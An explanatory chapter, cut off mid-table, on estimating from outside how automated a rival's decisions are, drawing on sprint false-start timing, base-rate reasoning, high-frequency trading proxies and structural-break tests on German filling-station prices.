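# Inferring a Rival's Degree of Automation from Its Observable Behaviour

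## What can be seen from outside, and what counts as evidence of automation

Software now makes many decisions that people used to make, such as which loan applications to refuse or what to charge for petrol. An outsider usually sees the decision but not who or what made it. An actor's *degree of automation* is the share of its decisions, or of the steps in each decision, that it makes without a person's judgement. *Outside inference* means estimating that share from what the actor does, without its cooperation or access to its internal records.

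Estimating a rival's degree of automation matters most when the two have promised each other to limit it. Suppose two lenders agree that people will keep deciding which applicants to refuse. Software would do the work faster and more cheaply, so each lender gains if it breaks the promise while the other keeps it, and each suspects that the other already has. Neither will let the other inspect its offices. Two states that promise to keep people in charge of certain weapons face the same problem, with more secrecy and higher stakes. A false suspicion can do as much damage as a real breach, because a lender that believes its rival has cheated has little reason to keep paying its own loan officers.

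### Degrees of human involvement

The lenders' promise is vaguer than it looks, because people are involved in some sense in all four of these arrangements. A loan officer might read each file and decide. Software might propose a refusal that takes effect only if the officer approves it. Software might instead send the refusal unless the officer vetoes it within the hour. Or people might write the rules for refusing, and software might apply them without anyone looking at individual cases.

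Engineers have graded such arrangements since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale from human control to computer control. In the eight-step version on PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, approval is the fifth step and veto the sixth. If the officer is away, the refusal goes out under the veto rule but not under the approval rule, though a refused applicant receives the same letter under both.

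Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale from human to machine makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when a well-designed camera or surgical robot gives its user a high degree of both. He also points to a refinement that splits a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and carrying out the choice. A lender could automate three of those stages, leave the choice to an officer, and still fully keep its promise. Much of what its rival then observed, such as letters sent within a second of the officer's click, would come from automation that the agreement allows.

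*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, so a rival's purchase of the best software on the market is weak evidence of how the rival uses it. To test a developer's claim about an agent's autonomy, the paper proposes running the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adding human help in stages until it reaches a pass mark. The tester must have the agent, which a firm observing a rival from outside does not. The paper also raises the concern that approvers will formally approve decisions but give them too little attention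 to affect them, a problem known as *nominal review*.

An agreement would do better to specify who acts at each stage, and what happens if the person does nothing, than to rely on labels alone, because the same label can mean different things. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several current scales. In one of them the "consultant" is an AI that a person may call on, while Feng and colleagues use the word for the person.

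### Four kinds of trace

A rival's behaviour reveals some of its internal arrangement. One sign is *response latency*, the time between an event and the actor's reaction to it. For example, when an e-mail reply arrives one second after the message, the recipient can tell without opening it that it is automatic, such as an out-of-office notice. Latency has been a natural thing to examine in high-frequency trading, where programs send and cancel orders within fractions of a second.

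*Timing regularity* covers patterns in when an actor acts. A lamp that comes on at exactly seven every evening while the owners are on holiday is on a timer. Burglars can work this out, so shops sell timers that vary the hour, for a few pounds each. This variation is *mimicry*, an automated system's imitation of human behaviour.

To assess *throughput*, an observer compares the number of decisions made with the number that the available people could have made. If the owner of a one-person shop answers 3,000 customer messages in an eight-hour day, the owner had less than ten seconds for each on average. The number of staff is often hard to determine from outside, so the observer may have to use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for one they cannot observe. For example, they might use job advertisements to estimate how many people read the messages.

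*Decision regularity* concerns what the actor decides, regardless of timing. If a pupil's translation matches the output of a free translation program word for word, including its odd choices, the teacher has evidence that the pupil used it, but only because she can run the program herself. An observer can't make this comparison with a rival's private software, though unusually consistent decisions across thousands of similar cases may still look unlike the work of twenty different officers.

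All four are harder to interpret under *mixed operation*, in which people and machines share the decisions. If software handles a lender's applications at night and officers handle them by day, the average response time describes neither the software nor the officers.

### Who can see what

How much an observer can learn from these traces depends on access. Some are public, so anyone can write down the prices on a filling station's board or replay the moves of an online chess game. A lender's letters go only to its applicants, but a competitor could submit test applications and time the replies.

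A law or an agreement may oblige the actor to file other records, such as a count of refusals with the time of each and a statement of whether a person took part. These records can be far more detailed than public traces, but they are weakened by the fact that the actor writes them, so their main value may lie in comparison. For example, a lender contradicts itself if it declares that a person reviews every file but reports times that show four hundred refusals in one minute.

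Some records, such as staff rosters, software logs and sworn testimony, can be obtained only by a regulator or a court. Using them goes beyond outside inference, but they can supply *labelled data*, examples for which it is known whether a person or a machine acted. Without such examples, nobody can measure how often a test based on traces visible from outside is wrong. The parties to an agreement can also shift the boundaries between these levels by requiring each side to publish times it would otherwise keep private.

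### Fast reactions and slow ones

Latency gives the strongest evidence of the four, but only when a reaction is too fast for any person, which shows that a machine acted. A slow reaction could come from a person or from software programmed to wait.

Athletics has applied this kind of inference to runners for decades. Sensors on the starting blocks time each sprinter's first push after the gun. Under the current rules, set out in Scottish Athletics' *Key Rules and Regulations* (2026), certified equipment sounds a signal in the starter's headphones whenever a reaction takes less than 0.100 seconds. The starter then recalls the race and checks the readings to confirm who was responsible. The reasoning is that nobody can hear the gun and respond in under a tenth of a second, so the runner must have guessed.

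It is hard to tell whether a reaction time under 0.1 seconds shows that a runner guessed the start. At the 2022 World Championships, officials disqualified the American hurdler Devon Allen from the 110-metre hurdles final for reacting in 0.099 seconds. He had recorded 0.101 in the semifinal. *On Devon Allen's Disqualification at the 2022 World Track and Field Championships* (Fiore, Schifano and Yan, 2025) fits a statistical model to men's semifinal and final starts from 1999 to 2023, and estimates that a runner who does not guess will react in under 0.1 seconds about once in 362 starts.

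Laboratory work suggests that people can be faster still. In *Sprint starts and the minimum auditory reaction time*, Pain and Hibbs (2007) put sensitive force sensors in the blocks and had nine athletes start to a signal given at random moments. In two of the conditions, a fifth of starts came in under 100 milliseconds, and they concluded that the true limit can lie below 85. The athletics federation also commissioned a study of seven Finnish sprinters, Komi, Ishikawa and Salmi's *IAAF Sprint start research project* (2009). It advised lowering the federation's limit to 80 or 85 milliseconds, according to Lee (2010) in *Changing the IAAF Reaction Time Rule (Part 2)*.

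Other researchers, working from competition results, give the opposite advice. Lipps, Galecki and Ashton-Miller (2011), in *On the Implications of a Sex Difference in the Reaction Times*, used the fastest start of each of 425 sprinters at the Beijing Olympics to estimate the human limit at 109 milliseconds for men and 121 for women. No recorded time fell between 100 and 117. If those estimates are right, the rule fails to catch some sprinters who guess when the gun will fire. Brosnan, Hayes and Harrison (2017), in *Effects of false-start disqualification rules on response-times of elite-standard sprinters*, studied championship starts from 1999 to 2014 and proposed raising the rule's limit by 15 milliseconds for men and 19 for women.

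Much of the disagreement comes from the equipment. A simple sensor registers a start only once the push on the block passes a set force, and that force takes time to build. When Pain and Hibbs applied such a rule to a sample of their own trials, the measured times rose by 26 milliseconds on average. Adding 26 to 85 gives 111, very near the figure for men in Beijing. The company that timed the Beijing races would not tell Lipps and colleagues what force it used. *On the apparent decrease in Olympic sprinter reaction times* attributes a later fall in Olympic reaction times to lower force settings, not to better training. The limit therefore depends on both the runner and the instrument. *Sprint Start Regulation in Athletics* (2021), a review of the field, found that certified systems still differ in how they detect a start.

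Better sensors do not settle whether a sprinter reacted to the gun or anticipated it. Milloz, Harrison and Hayes (2020), in *Contribution of new start information system prototype to the false start detection*, placed a force plate under the hands of twenty sprinters, because the arms react before the feet push. In ten starts that certified equipment timed at 100 to 119 milliseconds, and so passed as legal, the hands reacted after 47 milliseconds on average. The researchers judge that those runners probably anticipated the gun. But in the fifty slower starts the hands reacted after 76 milliseconds on average, and the minimum reaction time the researchers cite is 73 to 83 milliseconds, so by the same reasoning a large share of ordinary starts would also be guesses.

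Slower starts are harder to judge, because a runner who guesses and happens to move 150 milliseconds after the gun looks exactly like one who listened. Pain and Hibbs included a condition in which athletes were free to guess. One athlete averaged 104 milliseconds in that condition and 106 when starting normally, a difference that no official would notice, but the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was 124 milliseconds when guessing and 16 when starting normally. A large set of reaction times can therefore reveal guessing that a single time would not, unless the actor has arranged for the whole set to look right.

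The shortest time a person needs to make a lending decision is much longer than a tenth of a second, because someone has to read the file. It is also much less definite, because it depends on the length of the file, whether the officer has seen it before, and how much reading counts as judgement. An officer who decides on Monday to refuse an applicant if a certain payment fails on Friday has made the decision, even if software sends the letter within a millisecond of the failure. The speed proves only that a machine carried out the last stage. An hour's delay is equally consistent with an officer reading for an hour and with software waiting an hour for a veto that never comes.

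### How often an accusation would be wrong

Inconclusive evidence has to be weighed, and people do this badly by intuition. Suppose 1,000 lenders have promised to keep people making the decisions, and 10 of them cheat by automating. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are truly automated, is 1%. An inspector's test flags 95% of the cheats, but it also flags 1% (its *false positive rate*) of the honest firms.

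| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 firms that cheat | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 990 firms that keep the promise | 9.9 | 980.1 |

The inspector will flag about 19 firms, and about half of the accusations will be wrong. The test is good and catches nearly all the cheats, but there are so many honest firms that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the cheats it catches.

The *likelihood ratio* expresses the strength of the evidence separately from the base rate. It is the chance of a flag if the firm cheats divided by the chance of a flag if it does not, here 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it:

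(10 / 990) × 95 ≈ 0.96

That is slightly worse than even odds. A lender that started with even odds that its rival was cheating would finish at 95 to 1 on the same evidence. Two observers can therefore read the trace correctly and still disagree about the accusation. A lender judging a single rival also has no population of 1,000 firms from which to take the base rate.

The ratio also shows why a fast reply is stronger evidence of automation than a slow one. People almost never react faster than the human limit, so the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is very large. If a cheat programs its software to wait as long as a loan officer would, a slow reply is equally likely from either, so the ratio is 1 and the reply doesn't change the odds of automation.

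The more decisions an observer watches, the more false alarms there will be. At one honest start in 362, a thousand honest starts would produce nearly three under the limit, and if the starts were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 94%. An observer who judged a rival by the most suspicious of a thousand decisions would therefore accuse almost every honest rival. Counting the suspicious decisions works better, but errors tend to cluster, so several may have the same cause. Fiore and colleagues cite 25 reactions under 0.115 seconds in the men's short sprints at the 2022 championships, against 3 in 2019, and found that the same athletes reacted faster in 2022 than in 2019 or 2023. They suspect the timing system, so a second fast reading from the same equipment would have added little to the case against Allen.

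Even the figure of one in 362 assumes that the disqualified runners' starts were genuine reactions rather than guesses. Without those 17 starts, the estimate drops to about one in 508. Nobody can say which is closer to the truth, because no record exists of what the runners heard before they moved. A lender can at least time its own loan officers to learn what human work looks like, but it has no such sample of its rival's software.

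## High-frequency trading: recognising machines by the speed and pattern of their orders

A few stock exchanges have given researchers records that mark which orders came from software, so researchers can run a test on the public data and check the results against those records. Exchanges also timestamp every order to a thousandth of a second or better, so if latency can reveal automation in any setting, it should do so in this one.

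### What the public can see of a trade

A stock exchange keeps an *order book* for each share, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. If the highest offer to buy is £9.98 and the lowest offer to sell is £10.01, those prices are the best quotes. A trader who then offers to buy at £9.99 joins the list and raises the best quote for buying, while one who offers £10.01 buys at once from whoever was waiting to sell. Every instruction to the exchange to place, revise or cancel an order is a *message*.

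*High-frequency trading* is the use of very fast software by firms that trade with their own money. Many of these firms offer to buy and sell the same share at the same time, and earn the small gap between the two prices. When the price moves, they have to withdraw their old offers before someone else trades on them, so they send many messages and spend heavily on speed. Investment funds mostly use slower programs called agency algorithms. A fund manager might decide to buy half a million shares, and the program splits the purchase into small orders and sends them to the exchange over several hours. Software sends the orders in both cases, but with an agency algorithm a person chooses the share and the amount.

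Anyone can pay for a feed of an exchange's messages, but the feed does not name the traders. Traders prefer this anonymity because if others knew that a fund was halfway through a large purchase, the price would rise before the fund could finish buying. *Low-latency trading* (Hasbrouck and Saar, 2013) uses the feed from the American exchange Nasdaq, which gives each visible order a reference number. An observer can use this number to match an order to its cancellation, but nothing in the feed links that order to the trader's next one, which gets a new number.

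### Counting fast messages

Some of the activity in the feed is plainly too fast for people. Hasbrouck and Saar studied what happened on Nasdaq in October 2007 and June 2008 after somebody improved the best quote. The fastest responses peaked after 2 to 3 milliseconds, while they put human reaction time at about 200 milliseconds. In one stock, they found a program that repeatedly placed and cancelled an order to sell 100 shares, often within ten milliseconds. It sent 142 messages in 78 seconds.

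Researchers usually want to know how much high-frequency trading there is, in which shares and on which days, so they need proxies they can count. *Identifying High Frequency Trading activity without proprietary data* (Chakrabarty, Comerton-Forde and Pascual, 2022) compares nine popular ones. The simplest are the numbers of messages and cancellations. Another is the number of "fleeting orders", which traders revise or cancel within 100 milliseconds of placing them. "Speed of response" is the number of reactions that arrive within 100 milliseconds of a better quote. Researchers also count immediate-or-cancel orders, which the exchange must fill on arrival or discard, and which suit traders trying to get a price that will soon be gone.

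A 100-millisecond limit is much less reliable for recognising machines than for catching false starts in athletics, because a sprinter waits for one gun, whereas the quotes in a busy share change constantly. An order that someone considered for ten minutes will often arrive just after an unrelated change. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026) times each order from the latest change in the best quotes. Orders that its proxy marks as high-frequency had median response times of 0.02 to 0.04 seconds, depending on order size. The unmarked orders had medians of 0.06 to 0.16 seconds, which would also be faster than human reactions. Slower software probably sent some of them. But slower traders may be acting on earlier quotes, as the paper points out, in which case the method makes them look faster than they are.

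### Linking messages into strategic runs

For their own proxy, Hasbrouck and Saar try to reconstruct what a single program did. A *strategic run* is a chain of messages that probably came from one algorithm moving a single order. Whenever a trader cancels an order, the researchers look for a new order within the next 100 milliseconds, in the same direction (buying or selling) and for the same number of shares. If they find one, they link the two and continue from the new order until the chain breaks. Here is an invented example.

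| Seconds after 10:00 | Message | What the rule does with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | Order A: buy 200 at £9.98 | Starts a run |
| 0.850 | Cancel A | Adds it to the run |
| 0.852 | Order B: buy 200 at £9.99 | Links it: same direction and size, 2 milliseconds later |
| 0.900 | Order C: buy 500 at £9.98 | Leaves it out: different size |
| 1.400 | Cancel B | Adds it to the run |
| 1.403 | Order D: buy 200 at £10.00 | Links it: 3 milliseconds later |
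| 3.000 | Cancel D | Adds it to the run |
| 3.450 | Order E: buy 200 at £10.00 | Starts a new run: 450 milliseconds is too long |

The links in the first run are guesses, since a different trader might have wanted 200 shares just after order A disappeared. Hasbrouck and Saar therefore count only runs of ten messages or more, because a long false run would need an unbroken series of such coincidences. This rule excludes the first run, which has six messages, and about three quarters of the runs on Nasdaq, but the longer runs contained over 60% of all the linked messages. In nearly half of the links, the new order came within a millisecond of the cancellation, which also makes coincidence less likely.

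The researchers also weight each run by how long it lasts. A run that is active for one minute of a ten-minute interval adds 0.1 to the measure. If the rule wrongly cuts one long run into two, the total barely changes.

Nasdaq has released data for 120 shares with the trades of 26 high-frequency firms marked. Hasbrouck and Saar compared their measure with these labels in 60 of the shares, over ten-minute intervals in June 2008. The correlation (1 if two quantities move exactly in step, 0 if they are unrelated) was between 0.63 and 0.69. It was just over 0.8 when they compared only the rankings, which reduces the influence of extreme intervals.

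### Checking the proxies against labelled messages

The National Stock Exchange of India has better labels because they cover every message, not only trades. They record whether the trader entered the order through the exchange's system for algorithmic orders and, if so, whether it was for the trader's own account or a client's. Chakrabarty and colleagues treat algorithmic orders for the trader's own account as high-frequency trading, those for clients as agency algorithms, and everything else as non-algorithmic. They studied the 50 shares in the exchange's main index from May to July 2015.

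The researchers first had to adapt the strategic run to the Indian exchange, which charges algorithmic traders by the number of messages they send. A revision takes one message, while a cancellation and a replacement take two. Traders there mostly revise. A rule that counted only cancellations would miss much of the behaviour it was designed to detect, so the researchers also counted quick revisions as links.

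They then computed each proxy twice, once from the high-frequency firms' messages alone and once from everybody's, as an outsider would have to. The table gives the average counts per share per minute for six of the nine proxies. The fifth column, calculated here from those averages, is the high-frequency firms' share of the total. The last column is the correlation between the two versions of the proxy over 30-second intervals.

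| | High-frequency | Agency algorithms | Non-algorithmic | High-frequency share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 654.08 | 204.12 | 55.76 | 72% | 97% |
| Cancellations | 16.51 | 17.27 | 2.10 | 46% | 78% |
| Fleeting orders | 82.24 | 26.89 | 6.46 | 71% | 92% |
| Responses within 100 ms | 38.27 | 11.93 | 0.55 | 75% | 94% |
| Immediate-or-cancel orders | 10.85 | 8.05 | 0.17 | 57% | 82% |
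| Strategic runs | 10.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 95% | 98% |

The correlations ranged from 68% to 98% across nine proxies and several interval lengths. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that all the proxies capture high-frequency trading.

That is too generous, because some of the correlation is automatic. The outsider's count includes the very messages that it is supposed to detect. Write *H* for the high-frequency firms' messages and *O* for everyone else's, so that the outsider sees *H* + *O*. If the two vary independently, with standard deviations σ_H and σ_O, the correlation between *H* and the total is

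σ_H / √(σ_H² + σ_O²)

If *H* and *O* have equal standard deviations, the correlation is 1/√2, or about 71%, even though the total contains no information about who sent what. If the standard deviation of *H* is three times that of *O*, the correlation is 95%. The table fits this explanation well. The correlation is lowest for cancellations, where high-frequency firms made up less than half of the total, and highest for strategic runs, where they made up nearly all of it.

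If high-frequency firms send most of the messages, the total is a fair guide to how active they are, even though the correlation is automatic. But the outsider has to know that they do, which is close to what the proxy was meant to establish. In a market where people did more of the trading, a burst of messages after news might come mainly from them, and an outsider using the same proxy would mistake it for high-frequency trading.

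Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a further test that partly deals with this. They removed the part of the high-frequency firms' activity that rose and fell with other traders' activity, then measured how well each proxy explained the remainder. Strategic runs explained 79% of its variation over 30-second intervals, message counts 34% and cancellations 29%. The proxies still include the high-frequency messages, so the overlap remains, but the ranking is informative. Strategic runs did best because hardly anyone else produces them. The non-algorithmic traders in a typical share generated about one every 50 minutes.

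The study was not designed to measure how strongly a fast response suggests that software of any kind sent the message, but its averages allow a rough estimate. Algorithms sent about 15 messages for every one from the non-algorithmic traders. Among responses within 100 milliseconds, the ratio was about 91 to 1, so a fast response multiplied the odds of automation by about six. This is weak evidence for a limit well below human reaction time. Coincidence is a likely reason, since about 1% of the non-algorithmic traders' messages followed a better quote that closely. The figure was just under 6% for both high-frequency firms and agency algorithms, so this threshold did not distinguish between the two.

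Even these labels may be wrong for some orders. In a typical share, traders labelled non-algorithmic revised or cancelled about six orders a minute within 100 milliseconds of placing them, which is faster than anyone can react. The label records how an order entered the exchange, so some of the "non-algorithmic" orders may have come from software running on the trader's own computer.

### Learning the pattern from labelled data

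All of these proxies started with a researcher's idea of how a fast trader behaves. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) instead used a program to find patterns in Nasdaq's labelled data. The program's inputs were 24 public figures for each share on each day, such as the number of trades, the gap between the best quotes, and the depth of the book (how much is on offer at those quotes). None of the 24 is a response time. The program built many decision trees from the data. Each tree groups the days by simple rules, such as whether a share had more than a certain number of trades, and assigns a level of high-frequency trading to each group. The final estimate is the average over all the trees.

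The researchers trained the program on data from January to June 2009 and tested it on data from July to December. It separately estimated the fraction of trading in which a high-frequency firm's waiting order was accepted and the fraction in which a high-frequency firm accepted someone else's order. With differences between stocks included, the program's estimates explained 74% of the variation in the first fraction, while the number of messages alone explained 53%. For the second, the figures were 50% and 24%.

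Most of that success comes from ranking shares by how much high-frequency trading they attract. Some attract far more than others year after year, and even a crude proxy can put them in order. When the researchers removed these lasting differences and market-wide movements, the number of messages explained 0.7% of the remaining variation for waiting orders and 0.3% for the accepting side. The new estimates explained 3% and 0.8%. Ibikunle and colleagues rightly call this an improvement on the older proxies, but nearly all of the change over time remains unexplained. Someone watching a rival for a breach needs to detect such changes, which the next section examines using filling stations.

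The American labels stop in 2009, while the researchers' estimates run to 2023. To check the later years, they used changes in exchange delays that affect machines but that people would not notice. In July 2017 the exchange NYSE Amex introduced a *speed bump*, which deliberately delayed messages by 700 microseconds (millionths of a second) per round trip. That is less than a hundredth of the time a person takes to react, but it removes much of the advantage of being fast. Compared with shares on other exchanges, the estimates for Amex shares fell by 4.6% for waiting orders and 2.8% for the accepting side. When Nasdaq cut the delay on one of its data feeds from three milliseconds to one in October 2011, the estimates rose by about 1%.

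The estimates moved in the right direction both times, though nobody knows the true size of the changes. There is another possible explanation for the fall at Amex. The program infers high-frequency trading from things like depth and the gap between quotes, and other researchers found that trading conditions at Amex worsened after the delay. The estimates could have fallen for that reason even if the fast traders had stayed. (A minimum delay can also be a rule that two rivals agree on, a possibility for the section on monitoring agreements.)

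Labelled data from Euronext Paris allowed a more direct test. Ibikunle and colleagues trained a program on data from 2009 and compared its estimates with the labels for 2010 and 2017. The estimates had little accuracy in either year, explaining between 0.07% and 0.34% of the variation in the labelled data after lasting differences between shares were removed. They were no worse after eight years than after one.

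A further weakness of the Paris labels is that the French regulator classes a firm as high-frequency by how quickly and how often it cancels orders. A firm can qualify by making at least 100,000 cancellations a year, if the cancelled orders last less time than the market average. A firm whose software placed orders and left them alone would be labelled non-high-frequency, and a program trained on those labels would learn to miss it. Nasdaq's labels also rest partly on what the exchange knows about each firm's trading style. The Indian labels are the best of the three for testing whether a method detects automation and not just speed.

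### Timing from inside the exchange

More precise clocks remove one of the difficulties. *Nanosecond Microstructure* (Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp) uses records from Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, that are accurate to a billionth of a second. It covers futures on an index of large eurozone companies from January to August 2025, and measures the time from the most recent trade to each order or other change in the order book. It attributes reactions in under one microsecond to specialised chips that follow very simple rules, and reactions in one to ten microseconds to fast software. It puts all slower reactions in a third group. The fastest reactions cluster tightly between 0.11 and 0.12 microseconds, and those of the fast software between 4.4 and 4.8.

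An order is unlikely to arrive within ten microseconds of an event by coincidence. The researchers count about a million events in a trading day of seven and a half hours, which gives a 0.04% chance that one falls in any particular ten-microsecond window. At the same rate, an average of 3.7 events occur every 100 milliseconds, so almost any order will arrive within 100 milliseconds of an event.

The slow group is much harder to interpret because it contains both people and ordinary software. The middle half of its reaction times lies between 107 and 218 milliseconds. The method also assumes that every order is a reaction to the latest trade, so these times may reflect how often trades occur as much as how fast anyone responds. The groups classify reactions rather than firms, so a bank that uses both a specialised chip and a human trader would have reactions in more than one group.

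Researchers have needed non-public records to say anything about individual firms. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2020), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used legal powers to obtain nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange and looked for races in them. A race occurs when news makes a quote out of date and several fast traders try to accept the quote while its owner tries to cancel it. The exchange acts on whichever message it processes first. The public feed shows only the winner's trade or cancellation, because the losers' messages do not change the order book, so an outsider cannot tell that there was a race.

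Aquilina and colleagues included the failed messages and counted an average of 537 races a day in each of the 100 largest British shares, or about one a minute. The winner was most often ahead by five to ten microseconds. Races accounted for about 22% of trading in those shares. Because the records identified the participants, the researchers could also show that three firms won about 55% of the races and lost about 66% of them (a race can have several losers). A suspicious rival would want this kind of finding, but getting it required a legal demand.

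### The regulator's definition, and why it found both 24% and 43%

EU law defines high-frequency trading in order to regulate it. According to a summary by FIA, a futures industry trade association, the definition includes a system that initiates, generates, routes or executes orders without human intervention in each one, and a high rate of messages. *High frequency algorithmic trading technique*, the article on message rates as retained in British law, sets one threshold at an average of two messages a second in any single share or other instrument. That is 57,600 messages in an eight-hour day, far more than a person could type.

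The message-rate threshold for high-frequency trading separates fast algorithms from slower ones, but it does not test for automation itself. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, tells firms to review their own trading at least once a month. If a firm asks its exchange to estimate its message rate, the exchange should count only the messages that algorithms generated, so it must already know which messages those are. A program that sends one order a minute falls below the threshold even if nobody is watching it.

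The definition is broad about human involvement as well. According to National Law Review's summary of the rule, a system has "no or limited human intervention" if it makes decisions at any stage from initiating an order to executing it. An agency algorithm that chooses only where to send a fund manager's order would qualify. The lenders in the earlier example would want nearly the opposite rule, one that allows software at every stage except the choice.

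Before the rule existed, the regulator tried to measure how much high-frequency trading there was. It collected 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages from May 2013, covering 100 shares in nine countries, according to Markets Media's *Esma Struggles to Define HFT*. Its estimate of high-frequency trading's share of the value traded was 24% by one method and 43% by another. Mondo Visione's *ESMA Report Looks Into Extent Of HFT Activity In EU Equity Markets* (2014) gives these figures as lower and upper bounds.

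The regulator reached the lower figure by classifying firms, counting the trades of those whose main business is high-frequency trading. This leaves out investment banks, as WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* explains, although some banks have desks that trade just as fast. The regulator reached the higher figure by classifying behaviour. For each share, it looked at how long orders lasted before the trader changed or withdrew them, so a bank could count as high-frequency in one share and not in another. This method includes the banks' fast desks, but probably also agency algorithms that are merely quick. In the Indian data, agency algorithms produced about a quarter of all fleeting orders.

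The gap between 24% and 43% is only partly due to measurement error. It also arises because one method classifies companies by type and the other classifies orders by how they behave. The regulator accepted in the abstract of *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* that no approach captures high-frequency trading exactly. Mixed operations such as banks will cause this problem in any industry. Two rivals who agreed to limit "automated firms" could disagree with two who agreed to limit "automated decisions" about whether the same bank had complied.

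### One firm, and slower software

Nearly all of these methods estimate how much fast trading there is in a share or a market. A strategic run of 142 messages is very good evidence of a program, but an observer cannot tell from the feed whose it was. Unlike these researchers, a rival outside financial markets usually knows whose behaviour it is watching. A refusal letter, for example, has the lender's name on it. But the rival also has far fewer observations, and no exchange to supply the labels.

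The more serious limit is that the methods separate fast traders from slow ones, and an automated trader can be slow. An agency algorithm can trade all day without responding faster than a person could, and by most of these measures it looks human. Most decisions outside trading do not reward a reaction in microseconds, so an automated rival there would have no reason to react that quickly.

Regular timing can sometimes expose slower software. If traders acted at random moments, their messages would be spread evenly within each second. On Nasdaq, Hasbrouck and Saar found peaks in message traffic 10 to 30 milliseconds after the start of each second, and again at about 150 milliseconds. They attribute these to agency algorithms that wake up once a second, check the market and respond. The pattern is visible only across a very large number of messages. Hasbrouck and Saar also thought the algorithms'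 designers might not have known about it, and might remove it after reading the paper. The designers could easily do so by making the program wait a random fraction of a second before each check.

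## German filling stations: dating the switch to pricing software

An observer may be able to detect software that acts no faster than a person by noticing when its owner's behaviour changed. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to infer from price records which German filling stations had begun to use pricing software, and when. They wanted to know whether such software raises petrol prices, but stations do not announce what they use. A lender who suspects that a rival uses software is in much the same position, because the stations are also named competitors that keep their methods secret but make decisions anyone can see.

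### A public record of every price

Since 2013, German filling stations have had to report every price change within one minute to a federal office, which passes it on to apps and websites so that drivers can find cheap petrol. An earlier draft with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), describes the data in detail. The data cover 16,027 stations, minute by minute, from January 2016 to December 2018. The economists subtracted tax and the wholesale price at the nearest refinery or storage site to get each station's margin, which averaged 8.3 cents a litre.

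For decades, firms have used pricing software that follows fixed rules. In the early 2010s, suppliers began selling European fuel retailers programs that set prices using what they learn from past prices, sales, weather and competitors' prices. These programs seem to have become common only in the mid-2010s. A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that the program from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available to stations since that summer.

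The date when German stations switched to pricing software is disputed. Harrington (2024) writes that they widely adopted a2i's software, but a2i told the economists studying the stations that it had never been active in Germany. Another supplier, Kalibrate, did have contracts with German brands, so the date may be right even if the magazine that reported it was wrong about a2i. The date matters because it is the main outside fact for checking the economists' results.

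### What should change when a station adopts the software

The economists first chose some *markers*, features of a station's pricing that the software ought to alter. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four, list the final set in an article that again has the same title:

- the number of price changes per day
- the speed of response to a competitor's price change
- the response to changes in the price of crude oil
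- the response to local weather

The 2020 draft used the first two and the average size of price changes. The final version dropped size, which was a weak measure because software might make larger or smaller changes, depending on what it learned about drivers.

According to the draft, stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine on average, and those with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54. A manager could easily change the price nine times a day and could respond to a competitor in much less than 54 minutes. The evidence of automation here is therefore a station's departure from its own past behaviour, whereas in high-frequency trading it was the speed itself.

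### Testing for a break at an unknown date

The economists did not know when each station installed the software, so they could not compare the weeks before with the weeks after. They tested every week as a possible switch date and chose the one at which the station's record changed most clearly. This is the Quandt likelihood ratio (QLR) test.

In its simplest form, the test looks for a change in a marker's average. Take a record of *T* weeks. First, fit a single average to the whole record, square each week's distance from it, and add up the squares. Call the total SSR₀. Then choose a candidate week τ, fit one average to the weeks before τ and another to the weeks from τ onwards, and add up the squared distances again to get SSR₁(τ). The second total is usually smaller, because two averages fit better than one. The *F-statistic* measures how much smaller it is, relative to the variation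 that remains:

F(τ) = (SSR₀ − SSR₁(τ)) / (SSR₁(τ) / (T − 2))

QLR = the largest F(τ) among all the candidate weeks

This example uses an invented station with eight weeks of data. The test excludes candidate switch dates near the start or end of the data, where one of the averages would be based on too few weeks.

| Week | Price changes per day | F if a break starts this week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | – |
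| 2 | 7 | – |
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 9 | 27.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 9 | – |

The average for all eight weeks is 7.5, and SSR₀ is 22. The best candidate is a break at week 5, which gives averages of 6 before the break and 9 after it and reduces the sum of squared residuals to 4, so F is (22 − 4) / (4 / 6) = 27.

Some date in every record will have the largest F-statistic, even if nothing changed, so the test also needs a threshold. This threshold has to be higher than for a date chosen in advance, because the largest of many F-statistics will often be large by chance. For a single change of average in a long record, with the first and last 15% of weeks left out, the usual threshold is about 8.7, compared with about 3.8 for a known date. The same method can find a change in a slope, such as how much a station's price moves when crude oil gets more expensive.

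In the draft, 13,133 stations (82%) had a significant break in at least one of the three markers. A single break is therefore poor evidence of new software, unless roughly that share of stations installed it within three years.

### Two breaks within four weeks

In the final version, a station counts as an adopter if its best-candidate breaks in at least two of the four markers fall within four weeks of each other. Here is another invented station, whose four breaks are all significant.

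| Marker | Before | After | Best-candidate week begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price changes per day | 6 | 9 | 12 June 2017 |
| Minutes to respond to a competitor | 70 | 52 | 3 July 2017 |
| Price rise when crude oil rises by 1 cent | 0.6 cents | 0.8 cents | 6 November 2017 |
| Price difference on a rainy day | 0 cents | 0.1 cents | 7 March 2016 |

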